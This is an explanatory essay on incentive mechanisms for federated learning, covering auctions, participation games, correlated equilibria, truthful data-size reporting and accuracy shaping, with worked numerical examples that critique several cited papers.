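*Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) describes an auction that lets devices join during training and caps spending. It splits the devices into two groups, each with half the budget, and uses the bids in one group to set the highest price the server will pay in the other. A device therefore can't raise its own price by bidding more. Honest bidding is optimal only while enough of the budget remains.

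These proofs assume that devices don't collude, but collusion is harder to prevent when the same devices bid against each other repeatedly. If the device with a cost of 4 bids 7, the two winners in the four-device example get 7 each instead of 4, and they could share the extra 6 with it. A company that owns both the cheapest device and the one that sets the price can raise its payment this way without colluding with anyone.

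Auctions also take effort to run. *Compensation Design* (2026) considers payments for content used by millions of AI agents and argues that holding a new auction for each use is impractical at that scale. It recommends simple payment rules that don't keep asking participants for their costs. A server that recruits from millions of phones in every training round would face a similar problem with auctions.

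### Winning without training

The server learns a device's cost from an honest bid, but the bid doesn't ensure that the device does the work. A device that plans to fake its update has almost no cost and can underbid everyone, so the auction favours such devices unless the server can tell which winners trained. Suppose the device with a cost of 7 intends to fake its training and bids 0.1. It wins alongside the device with a cost of 1, and each is paid 2. The honest device with a cost of 2 loses its place, and half the server's money goes to a device that did no training.

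*Auction-Based Ex-Post-Payment Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) proposes deciding the final payment after training. The auction sets each winner's maximum payment. The server then uses its own labelled data to measure each winner's performance, and pays the full amount to any winner that at least matches its past reputation.

A winner that falls short of its reputation may be paid less, but the payment formula partly compares winners with each other. If all of them perform at half the level their reputations suggest, each one's share of the total stays the same, and they all still get full pay. They lose only reputation, and a lower reputation makes them less likely to win later auctions.

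## Reported data sizes and a server that assigns who takes part

An auction needs a price from every device, but in Hu and colleagues' 2022 paper on the participation dilemma, the server asks each device only how much data it holds, then works out which devices should train. Unlike in the game where every player defects, the goal here isn't to get every device to contribute. The devices share a pool of money that barely grows as more of them join, so too many may want to take part.

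### The participation game

Each device either joins with all its data or stays out. A device that joins makes a profit of

*Vᵢ* = (*sᵢ* / *N*) × π − (β*sᵢ* + γ*w*)

where *sᵢ* is its number of samples, *N* is the total for all the devices that join, and π is the pool. The pool is 10 units multiplied by the model's accuracy, which the experiments take from the error curve for handwritten digits. The bracket is the device's cost. In the experiments, it consists of 0.001 units per sample and a fixed 3.5 units for communication. A device that stays out gets zero. The formula gives the model itself no value to the devices, and the server shares it with all of them anyway.

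With 500 samples, a device pays 0.5 + 3.5 = 4 units to take part.

| Devices with 500 samples that join | Pool | Profit of each | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| 2 | 8.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 9.21 | −0.93 | −2.79 |

If there are only two such devices, joining is the dominant strategy for both. A device earns 4.30 by joining if the other stays out and 0.48 if the other joins. Both therefore join and together earn 0.95, which matches Hu and colleagues' result for two devices. By taking turns, they could average 2.15 each.

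Economists call this excessive entry. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) traces it to two conditions: firms pay a fixed cost to enter a market, and each new firm takes business from the others. Both hold here. The second device spends 4 units and adds only 0.65 to the pool, but receives 4.48, because 3.82 of that comes out of the first device's income. In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best.

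They also show that variety can reverse the result, because a firm that sells something new may benefit customers by more than it earns. Similarly, the only device with images of sevens could improve the model a great deal, but its share of the pool depends only on how many samples it has.

### A private recommendation

Suppose three devices have 500 samples each. In one kind of Nash equilibrium, two join and the third stays out, for a combined profit of 0.95. In another, each device joins with a probability of about 73% and earns nothing on average.

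A coordinator can do better with a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1974. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008), describe a trusted intermediary who draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player only their own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red expects the other driver to go, so stopping is the better choice.

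Under the best scheme for the three devices, the server recommends "join" to one device in 49% of tasks and to two devices in the other 51%, choosing them at random. A device told to stay out can work out that there is a 66% chance that one other device is joining and a 34% chance that two are. If it joined anyway, it would gain 0.48 in the first case and lose 0.93 in the second, which averages out to zero, so it has no reason to disobey. A device told to join makes a profit whether or not another device joins too. The combined profit averages 2.60.

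The recommendations have to stay private, because a device that knew that only one other device was joining would join too. In Hu and colleagues' process, however, the server sends each device the whole set of probabilities, and the device derives its own decision from them. If the three devices drew separately at random, sometimes all of them would join and sometimes none would, and their average combined profit would fall from 2.60 to about 1.61.

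### Finding the best recommendations

Let **p** be a list of every device's decision, with 1 for joining and 0 for staying out, and let *G*(**p**) be the probability that the server draws that list. The server chooses the probabilities that maximize the devices' expected combined profit:

Σ *G*(**p**) × (*V*₁(**p**) + … + *Vₙ*(**p**))

The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. In addition, for each device *i* and each recommendation *pᵢ*,

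Σ *G*(*pᵢ*, **p**₋*ᵢ*) × [*Vᵢ*(*pᵢ*, **p**₋*ᵢ*) − *Vᵢ*(*pᵢ*′, **p**₋*ᵢ*)] ≥ 0

where *pᵢ*′ is the opposite action, **p**₋*ᵢ* lists the other devices' decisions, and the sum covers every such list. The condition means that obeying must pay at least as well as disobeying, averaged over what the server may have told the others.

This is a linear programme, because each unknown probability is only multiplied by a fixed number, so standard software can solve it. Its size is a problem, though, because there are 2ⁿ possible lists, which is 256 for eight devices and more than a billion for 30. Hu and colleagues divide the devices into small groups, in the order in which they report their data, and solve a separate programme for each group. If the groups stay the same size, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of devices.

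Their experiments may not have needed this shortcut. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show that when players are identical, only the number who choose each action matters, and a computer can find the best correlated equilibrium quickly. In the comparison of the two methods, every device had either 50 or 500 samples, so the server only needed to track how many of each kind joined. With 15 devices of each kind, there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations instead of more than a billion. Counting this way helps less when every device has a different amount of data. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also prove that for several other classes of game, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, although finding any one correlated equilibrium is not.

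### Why the approximation sometimes wins

Hu and colleagues compared the full programme with a version that splits the devices into two groups. The table gives the maximum combined profit under each method.

| Number of devices | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | 0.95 | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.94 | 2.99 | 3.02 |
| Two groups | 0.95 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 3.05 | 2.61 | 2.77 |

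The split version beats the exact optimum with four devices and again with eight, which an approximation of the same problem can't do. Hu and colleagues describe the results as close and don't explain the discrepancy.

One likely reason is that each group's programme leaves out the devices in the other group. The full programme's result for four devices, 2.60, is what the formulas give if three of the four have 500 samples. A device with 50 samples never joins, because its share can't cover its costs. Splitting these four devices puts two 500-sample devices in the first group and one in the second. The groups' optimums are 0.95 and 4.30, which average 2.62, matching the table. But all three 500-sample devices would then join and share one pool, and together they would lose 2.79.

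Splitting can therefore bring back the problem of too many devices joining, which the scheme is meant to prevent. If 30 devices with 500 samples each formed five groups, about seven of them would join on average, and their combined loss would be around 18 units.

The result for eight devices may instead arise because the researchers, who drew the data sizes at random, ran the two methods on different draws. The full programme's 2.94 is the optimum when five of the eight devices are large, while 3.05 is the optimum when all eight are.

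### Who gets to join

In another test with eight devices, Hu and colleagues varied one device's data between 50 and 1,000 samples and gave the other seven equal amounts.

| Samples held by each of the other seven | Smallest tested size at which the device joins |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 600 |

The two thresholds have different causes. In the first case, no other device ever joins, so the device only has to cover its own costs. With 50 samples, its reward would be 1.46 and its cost 3.55. According to the formulas, it would break even at about 75 samples.

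In the second case, Hu and colleagues plot decisions in which exactly one of the eight devices joins at every data size tested. The device whose data size is varied is the one that joins once it has more data than the others. Above about 630 samples, its share of the pool is so large that no device with 500 samples could profit by joining too, so the server no longer needs to randomize.

Training on a single device's data is hardly federated learning. On the error curve, a model trained on 500 images gets 17% of digits wrong, compared with 4% if all eight devices trained on 500 images each. The programme allows this outcome because it maximizes the devices' profit and leaves out the value of a better model to the server.

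The high fixed cost explains only part of the result. If it were a tenth as large, all eight devices would gain by joining and would together earn 2.8 units, but one device alone would still earn about 7.4. The pool cannot exceed 10 units, and the first device brings in most of that amount.

A server that can turn devices away doesn't need random recommendations. The randomness only discourages uninvited devices from joining, and in ordinary federated learning the server already picks the devices for each round. It could invite one device per task, rotate the invitation and ignore all other updates, which would give the devices a combined 4.30 per task instead of about 3. Mankiw and Whinston's remedy for excessive entry, a tax on entering, would also work. A joining fee of 0.5 units would leave a lone entrant with a profit of 3.80 but make joining slightly unprofitable for a second device.

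### Other participation games

*Energy Minimization for Participatory Federated Learning in IoT Analyzed via Game Theory* (2025) measures how much is lost when devices decide for themselves whether to take part. Each device chooses its probability of taking part by weighing its energy use against faster training and a reward for joining. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a central planner could achieve. The corresponding ratio of profits for the two devices above is 4.30 / 0.95, or about 4.5.

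Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that it is efficient. *DisC* (2026) proves that its participation game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The base station then schedules the devices with the highest participation levels at that equilibrium. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), devices choose how many samples to use, between a minimum and a maximum, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In Hu and colleagues' game with two large devices, it is also a Nash equilibrium for both to join, but this wastes most of the possible profit.

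When devices join to get the model rather than money, too few may take part. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023) studies participants who join to get better estimates than their own data can provide. In this game, a larger group attracts more members instead of leaving less for each. Once participants expect membership to exceed a tipping point, membership moves towards a stable size, which may include everyone.

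### Does the reporting rule make devices honest?

Hu and colleagues' server uses reported data sizes to recommend which devices take part and to divide the pool among them. Suppose two devices with 500 samples each join and one claims to have 1,000. The device that overstates its data receives two thirds of the pool instead of half, so its profit rises from 0.48 to 1.97, while the honest device makes a loss of about 1. Among eight devices with 500 samples each, one that claims 600 can get the only place. Witt and colleagues conclude that when pay depends on self-reported data, the dominant strategy is to report the best possible figures without training.

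Hu and colleagues propose a reward rule that they say makes truthful reports optimal. Each device has a private inclination to cheat, Θ, between 0 and 1. If it reports *s* samples and the server sets a reward rate *r*, the device receives *rs* plus an extra profit from cheating, which is Θ*s* + 1 at the default values. The server loses more when *r*, *s* and Θ are higher, and also when *r* departs from its normal value of 50. At the default values, its best rule is

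*r* = 50 − Θ*s* / 20

Given this rule, the device does best by reporting

*s* = 10 × (50 + Θ) / Θ

At the default Θ of 0.5, the best report is 1,010 samples. The device's true data size doesn't appear in either formula, so a device with 50 samples and one with 5,000 would both report 1,010. The best report depends only on Θ, the inclination to cheat, and strangely, it grows without limit as Θ approaches zero. A device with a Θ of 1 reports 510 samples, and one with a Θ of 0.1 reports 5,010.

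The server also can't apply the rule, because the rule contains Θ, which the server doesn't know. Asking devices for it would only give them another reason to lie. A device whose Θ is 0.5 would raise its maximum payoff about fivefold if it could persuade the server to use 0.1 instead.

The proof shows that a device gets a lower payoff from the report that would be best for some other Θ than from the report that is best for its true Θ. This holds for any rule under which the device has a single best report. A device therefore has no reason to imitate one with a different Θ, but the proof doesn't show that the number it reports equals the number of samples it holds.

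Hu and colleagues also appeal to the revelation principle, under which any outcome that players reach in equilibrium under one set of rules can also be reached under rules where they report their private information and honesty is their best choice. The principle doesn't guarantee that any particular set of rules makes honesty the best choice. To encourage honest reports of data size, the device's payoff would have to depend on the true size as well as the reported one, and here it doesn't. This problem can't show up in the simulations either, because they only calculate how the best payoffs change with the constants in the formulas.

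### Estimating the size from the update

A server could try to check a claim against the update itself. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, start from the fact that a device makes one correction to the model for every batch of samples. The server can therefore estimate the number of corrections in one pass through the data as

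total change in the model / (step size × average gradient × α)

The gradient is the direction and size of the correction computed from a batch, and α is an adjustment factor that a small extra network on the device predicts. Multiplying the result by the batch size gives the number of samples. The server also checks whether α falls in the range it learned beforehand for different amounts of data.

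Wu and colleagues tested this with 100 devices, ten of which trained in each round, while one device claimed three times its true amount of data. The server gives more weight to updates from devices that report more data. If ten devices with equal amounts of data train and one triples its claim, that device's weight rises from 10% to 25%. On small colour images, the false claim reduced accuracy by 2.6% to 3.8%, depending on the training method. With the check in place, accuracy stayed nearly the same as when every device was honest.

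But the device supplies both the average gradient and α, so a device that knew how the check worked might send false values that fit its claim. The estimate also counts corrections rather than different samples, so a device that went through 250 images twice would look much like one that went through 500 images once.

Devices may have a reason to exaggerate even if nobody pays them. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) considers participants who each want the shared average to be close to their own true value. If the true values are 10 and 0, honest reports give an average of 5, but the first participant can raise it to 10 by reporting 20. A device that overstates how much data it has similarly pulls the shared model towards its own data.

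The server could check reports more thoroughly if it had the data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) describes a scheme in which participants submit whole datasets and receive less of the others' data if their own data scores badly. It proves that, under its assumptions about the data, honest submission is optimal and nobody is worse off for taking part. But participants have to hand over their data, which federated learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

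## Using the model itself as the reward

If participants care enough about accuracy, the server may not need to pay them, because it can give a better model to those who contribute more. Most research on this idea concerns organisations such as hospitals and car makers, which want a good model for their own use.

Ordinary federated learning gives every participant the same model. The model is a public good because all of them can use it and one participant's use doesn't limit another's. Each participant bears the full cost of its own data but gets only part of the benefit from it.

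Suppose eight participants want the same model, each sample costs its supplier 0.001, and a model trained on *m* samples has an accuracy of 1 − 2/√*m*. A participant's payoff is the accuracy of its model minus the cost of its own samples. A participant training alone would stop at 100 samples, because the next one would raise accuracy by slightly less than 0.001. Its model would be 80% accurate, and its payoff would be 0.7.

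Now suppose the eight pool their samples and all receive the resulting model. Once one participant has supplied 100 samples, nobody gains by adding another. The next sample would be worth almost 0.008 to the eight together, but its supplier gets only an eighth of that and bears the whole cost. The federation ends up with the same 80% model that each participant could have trained alone.

The accuracy formula is a simple case of one in Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan's *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022). They prove that under ordinary sharing, only the participant with the lowest cost contributes, and it supplies exactly as much data as it would have used alone. If a task is too expensive for any single participant, nobody contributes.

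### Matching accuracy to contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, which gives each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how many samples that participant supplied. Let *m*\* be the number of samples a participant would use if it trained alone, and *c* its cost per sample.

- Up to *m*\* samples, it gets a model only as accurate as its own data would produce.
- Beyond *m*\*, each additional sample raises the accuracy of its model by slightly more than *c*.
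- The increase stops when the participant reaches the accuracy of the full shared model.

The server can lower a model's accuracy by training it on fewer samples or adding noise.

In the example, a participant who contributes 100 samples receives a model with 80% accuracy, 150 samples earn 85% and 200 earn 90%. The benefit of each extra sample slightly outweighs the burden of contributing it, so all eight participants keep adding samples until they receive the full model at about 256.

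| | Total samples | Accuracy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant trains alone | 100 each, not pooled | 80% | 0.70 |
| Ordinary sharing | 100 | 80% | 0.79 |
| Highest combined payoff | 400 | 90% | 0.85 |
| Accuracy shaping | 2,046 | 95.6% | 0.70 |

Accuracy shaping collects 20 times as much data as ordinary sharing, without payments. At equilibrium, everyone receives the full model. But a participant that stopped at 100 samples would get a model with 80% accuracy instead of the 95.4% the server could provide. This penalty affects only the participant that held back, unlike a threat to withhold the model from everyone.

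Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no other rule collects more data while leaving every participant at least as well off as if it trained alone. But each participant ends up with exactly the payoff it could have had alone. In the example, participants would be better off on average under ordinary sharing, even with free riders. The gain goes to people who rely on the more accurate model, such as passengers in self-driving cars.

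This argument is weaker for phones, because their owners are usually the people who use the model. A server designed to maximize the participants' payoff could instead give the full model to anyone who supplied 50 samples. Anyone who supplied fewer would get a model no better than one trained on their own data alone. Each participant would then supply 50 samples and get a payoff of 0.85.

Accuracy shaping can also make it possible to train a model that no participant would train alone. In the example, nobody would train alone if each sample cost 0.05, but eight participants could supply about 16.5 samples each and reach 83% accuracy. They would only break even, and nobody contributing would also be an equilibrium. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the server can rule out that equilibrium by committing to supply some data itself.

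### What the server has to know

To set these rewards, the server needs to know how accuracy depends on the amount of data, how many samples each participant really supplied, and what each sample cost. If the server relied on reported costs, participants would exaggerate them. In the example, a participant that claimed a cost of 0.002 instead of 0.001 could get 95.5% accuracy for only 166 samples, which would raise its payoff from 0.70 to 0.79.

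Karimireddy and colleagues also design a version for participants whose costs are known to be either low or high, but where the server can't verify which. The result resembles a menu of contracts, in which high-cost participants get a model less accurate than the full one and low-cost participants may keep some profit.

Their formal model also assumes that participants send the data itself to the server and that every sample is equally useful. These assumptions suit a public data pool for car makers better than a network of phones.

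### Applying the rule to phones

Accuracy shaping could nevertheless work for the eight mid-range devices in Hu and colleagues' game. Suppose the model's value to a device rises in proportion to its accuracy, up to 1.5 units, and the device saves the same amount for each image it skips. On their error curve, a device training alone would use about 340 of its 750 images and reach 78% accuracy. To get it to use the other 410, the server would have to offer it a model with at least 96.2% accuracy. The model trained on all 6,000 images has 97.0% accuracy, so all eight devices would use all their images without payment.

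The server would have to know how many images each device used, and it couldn't broadcast the same model to all of them. *Free-Rider Games for Federated Learning with Selfish Clients in NextG Wireless Networks* (2022) describes a wireless system in which devices that send no updates still receive the shared model because the server broadcasts it. Sending a different version to each device would use more radio capacity.

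*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (2023) combines accuracy shaping with payments. It proves that, in its model, each device contributes at least as much as it would alone and doesn't lose by taking part. In tests with 16 devices on handwritten digits and small colour images, the server's payoff was higher than under the comparison schemes. The server calculates the payments only after training, so devices must choose their contributions without knowing the rate.

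### Rewards during training

Degrading only the finished model may be too late, because participants already have copies from earlier rounds. *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* (Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes giving each participant its own version from the start of training.

In every round, the server improves a participant's version with an average of that participant's update and a random selection of the others' updates. The share of the others' updates that it includes is

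min(1, (*p* / *p*ₘₐₓ)^(1 − κ))

where *p* is the participant's contribution, *p*ₘₐₓ is a ceiling that the server sets, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how generously the server shares. With 50 participants, one that contributes a quarter of the ceiling gets the benefit of 13 of the other 49 updates if κ is 0, 25 if κ is 0.5, and all 49 if κ is 1. Wu and colleagues use a fixed ceiling because comparing participants with the highest contributor could let everyone contribute equally little and still receive everything.

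When participants have separate versions of the model, those with poor versions send poor updates, which make everyone else's models worse. Wu and colleagues therefore have the server occasionally replace a participant's version with a good reference model, with the same probability for each participant. They prove that all versions eventually reach the best possible model, provided contributions don't shrink too quickly. Like Luo and colleagues' proof, this one doesn't cover neural networks.

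Adding reference models weakens the incentive, because a free rider that waits long enough also gets the best model. In one experiment, 50 participants with different amounts of data trained on small colour images of 100 kinds of object. Without reference models, a participant that contributed very little reached 4.6% accuracy when κ was 0 and 19.2% when κ was 0.8. When κ was 0.5, introducing reference models with a 1% probability in each round reduced the correlation between contribution and final accuracy from 0.88 to 0.61.

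Wu and colleagues also measured how many participants received a model at least as accurate as one they had trained alone. Their method came first or tied for first in 24 of 29 settings, and in 17 of them every participant did at least as well as it had alone. When each participant had just three of ten kinds of small colour image, only 46% did at least as well, although the figure for the other methods was 2% at most. The experiments set contributions in advance, so they show how well rewards match contributions but not whether participants would contribute more.

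Keeping 50 versions of a model is practical for a group of hospitals, but with millions of phones, the server would have to store and send a different model for each one. Secure aggregation would also hide the individual updates that the server needs to combine.

### When participants have different data

Another participant's samples may be less useful to a participant than its own. Procaccia and colleagues tested this on handwriting by training classifiers on a fixed total number of samples drawn from two participants. One participant's error fell steadily as more of the samples came from its own data.

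In one theoretical model, participants collect just enough data to meet their own accuracy targets, and their selfishness wastes effort but does not produce a poor trained model.

Suppose Alice's data is 98% one kind of example and 2% another, and Bob's is the reverse. Both need a model that handles both kinds. If each supplies one sample, there is a 96% chance that the two samples include both kinds. If Bob supplies nothing, Alice needs about 160 samples to get the same chance. This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, because Bob already has what he needs and Alice would miss the 96% target if she supplied fewer.

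Alice and Bob could settle on the equilibrium that takes less effort. Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases, even the equilibrium that takes the least effort can take more than a coordinated plan, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the error that participants will tolerate. The logarithm rises slowly. Tightening the tolerated error from 10% to 0.01% makes it only four times as large. Sometimes the only equilibrium is one in which participants choose their amounts at random.

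Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, reach a more encouraging result for participants who decide only whether to join. Each has *n* samples, and the averages of their data are evenly spaced, with a gap of Δ between neighbours. Training alone gives a participant a loss of *a*/*n*, where *a* depends on the task. Joining a group of *k* gives it a loss of

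*a* / (*kn*) + distance between its own average and the group's

A larger group reduces the first term but usually increases the second for participants at its edges. At equilibrium, neighbours therefore form a group of about 2*a*/(*n*Δ) members. With 25 participants, 100 samples each, an *a* of 790 and a gap of 1, the group has 15 members. Those at its edges have a loss of 7.5, compared with 7.9 if they trained alone. The next neighbour stays out because joining would give it a loss of 8.0. If every participant had 200 samples, only seven would join, because each could train a better model alone.

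Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, since the first to join would gain nothing. Apart from that case, Yi and colleagues find that the equilibrium gives the best combined outcome under mild assumptions. Unlike in Procaccia and colleagues' model, joining costs nothing and members share all their data, so they cannot free-ride. The result therefore explains who might want to join a federation, but not how much effort they would put in.

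### Adjusting data amounts during training

Two methods from 2026 build participants' decisions into the training process itself. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, participants revise how much data they use after every round:

new amount = old amount − step size × (marginal cost − marginal benefit)

Within set limits, a participant therefore uses more data if an additional sample is worth more to it than the sample costs, and less otherwise. It sends the new amount to the server along with its update, and the server weights each update by the amount of data used to compute it.

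If the game has a property called strong monotonicity, which guarantees a single equilibrium, the distance from that equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage every round. At 10% per round, for example, less than 1% of the original distance remains after 44 rounds. One of the paper's own examples lacks this property because benefit and cost both rise in proportion to the amount of data. A participant therefore uses as much data as possible if each sample's benefit exceeds its cost, and as little as possible if the cost is greater.

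In experiments on handwritten digits and small colour images, participants settled on stable amounts of data and the shared model remained competitive. But the method finds the equilibrium without changing the incentives that produce it, so in the example with eight participants, such a process would settle at a total of 100 samples.

When there are several equilibria, an extended version can steer participants, without payments, to the one with the highest combined welfare. It adds a welfare term to each participant's adjustment, so participants have to follow a rule that isn't purely selfish while they adjust.

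### Weighting updates so that organisations stay

An organisation may also leave because the shared model works badly on its own data. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents FedUCA, a method that tries to prevent this by changing how much weight each organisation's update gets in the average.

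Each organisation removes its own update from the shared model, adds it back with different weights and tests the results on its own data. It then fits a curve to the accuracy at each weight and sends the server the three numbers that describe the curve, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server looks for weights that come as close as possible to meeting these demands. If it can't meet anyone's, it picks one organisation at random and gives it enough weight to stay.

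The server works with several possible sets of weights at once and gives each organisation its average weight across them. Suppose an organisation's accuracy in per cent is 60 + 80*r* − 100*r*², where *r* is its weight. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 give accuracies of 67% and 75%, which average 71%, while the average weight of 0.3 gives 75%. If the server keeps the average accuracy at or above the required level, the organisation's actual accuracy will be at least 4 percentage points above that level.

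Yashwanth and colleagues tested FedUCA with organisations that reject the shared model and send no update if it doesn't meet their needs. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when the data was spread most unevenly.

| Method | Clothing | Small colour images, 10 kinds | Small colour images, 100 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 53.3% | 16.6% | 4.1% |
| Ordinary averaging after five compulsory rounds | 77.6% | 47.7% | 33.5% |
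| FedUCA | 83.2% | 66.9% | 42.5% |

Between 51% and 54% of organisations took part under FedUCA, compared with less than 12% under ordinary averaging. Without FedUCA, organisations left after a poor early model, which made the next model worse. Requiring participation for five rounds prevented much of this damage. When the data was spread more evenly, it brought ordinary averaging to within 1.2 percentage points of FedUCA on the 100-class image task.

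Using five sets of weights instead of one raised participation from 29% to 53% on the ten-class image dataset. This is surprising because each organisation ends up with one average weight, which the server could have chosen directly. The safety margin may help because the fitted curves are only estimates. With several sets, the server also follows a rule that keeps the weights more equal.

FedUCA guarantees only that training approaches a good model. Some error remains, partly because the weights that keep organisations from leaving aren't the ones that best represent all the data. The method also ignores the computing and communication that training requires, and it assumes that organisations report honestly, although one could demand a higher accuracy than it needs. Yashwanth and colleagues designed it for organisations, which leave for different reasons than a phone owner who wants to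 save battery.

### One organisation or an alliance

Participants could also try to raise contributions without relying on the server. Chen, Hu and Jiang's *Alliance Makes Difference?* (2022), which extends their shorter *Social Welfare Maximization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022), studies organisations that repeatedly train models together. For each task, an organisation chooses how many of 33 rounds to join. If no organisation could profit by training alone, each does best by joining no rounds, whatever the others do.

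Chen and colleagues propose that one organisation use a zero-determinant strategy, the kind of rule behind collective extortion. That organisation sets the probabilities of its choices to hold all the organisations' total payoff at the highest level it can enforce. They report that in simulations with ten organisations, the total settled at the same level within seven tasks, no matter what the other nine did.

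Their own accuracy formula makes this hard to believe. Suppose all ten organisations are alike, joining every round costs each of them 1 unit, and the model is worth 3 units to each if everyone joins every round, for a total payoff of 20. If the other nine never join, one organisation can raise the total to at most 5.1. If the other nine always join, the total is at least 19.6, even if the last one never does. No strategy can therefore hold the total at the same level in both cases. The proof applies only when all the required probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which is impossible here.

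An alliance has more influence. Chen and colleagues found that when a third of the organisations adopted the strategy together, they could secure a total payoff of about 60% of that under full participation. In the example, three of the ten organisations could do this by joining every round. The total would be 11.9 out of 20 if the other seven never joined, and higher if they did.

The alliance's three members would bear all the cost and get 0.49 units each, while the seven free riders would get 1.49 each. A member that left while the other two continued would get 1.10. But if its departure ended the alliance, everyone would get nothing from the next task onwards. In that case, a member would do better to stay if it valued each future task at least 55% as much as the one before. Hospitals that expect to work together for years might value future tasks that much, but phones that a server recruits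 for a single task would not.
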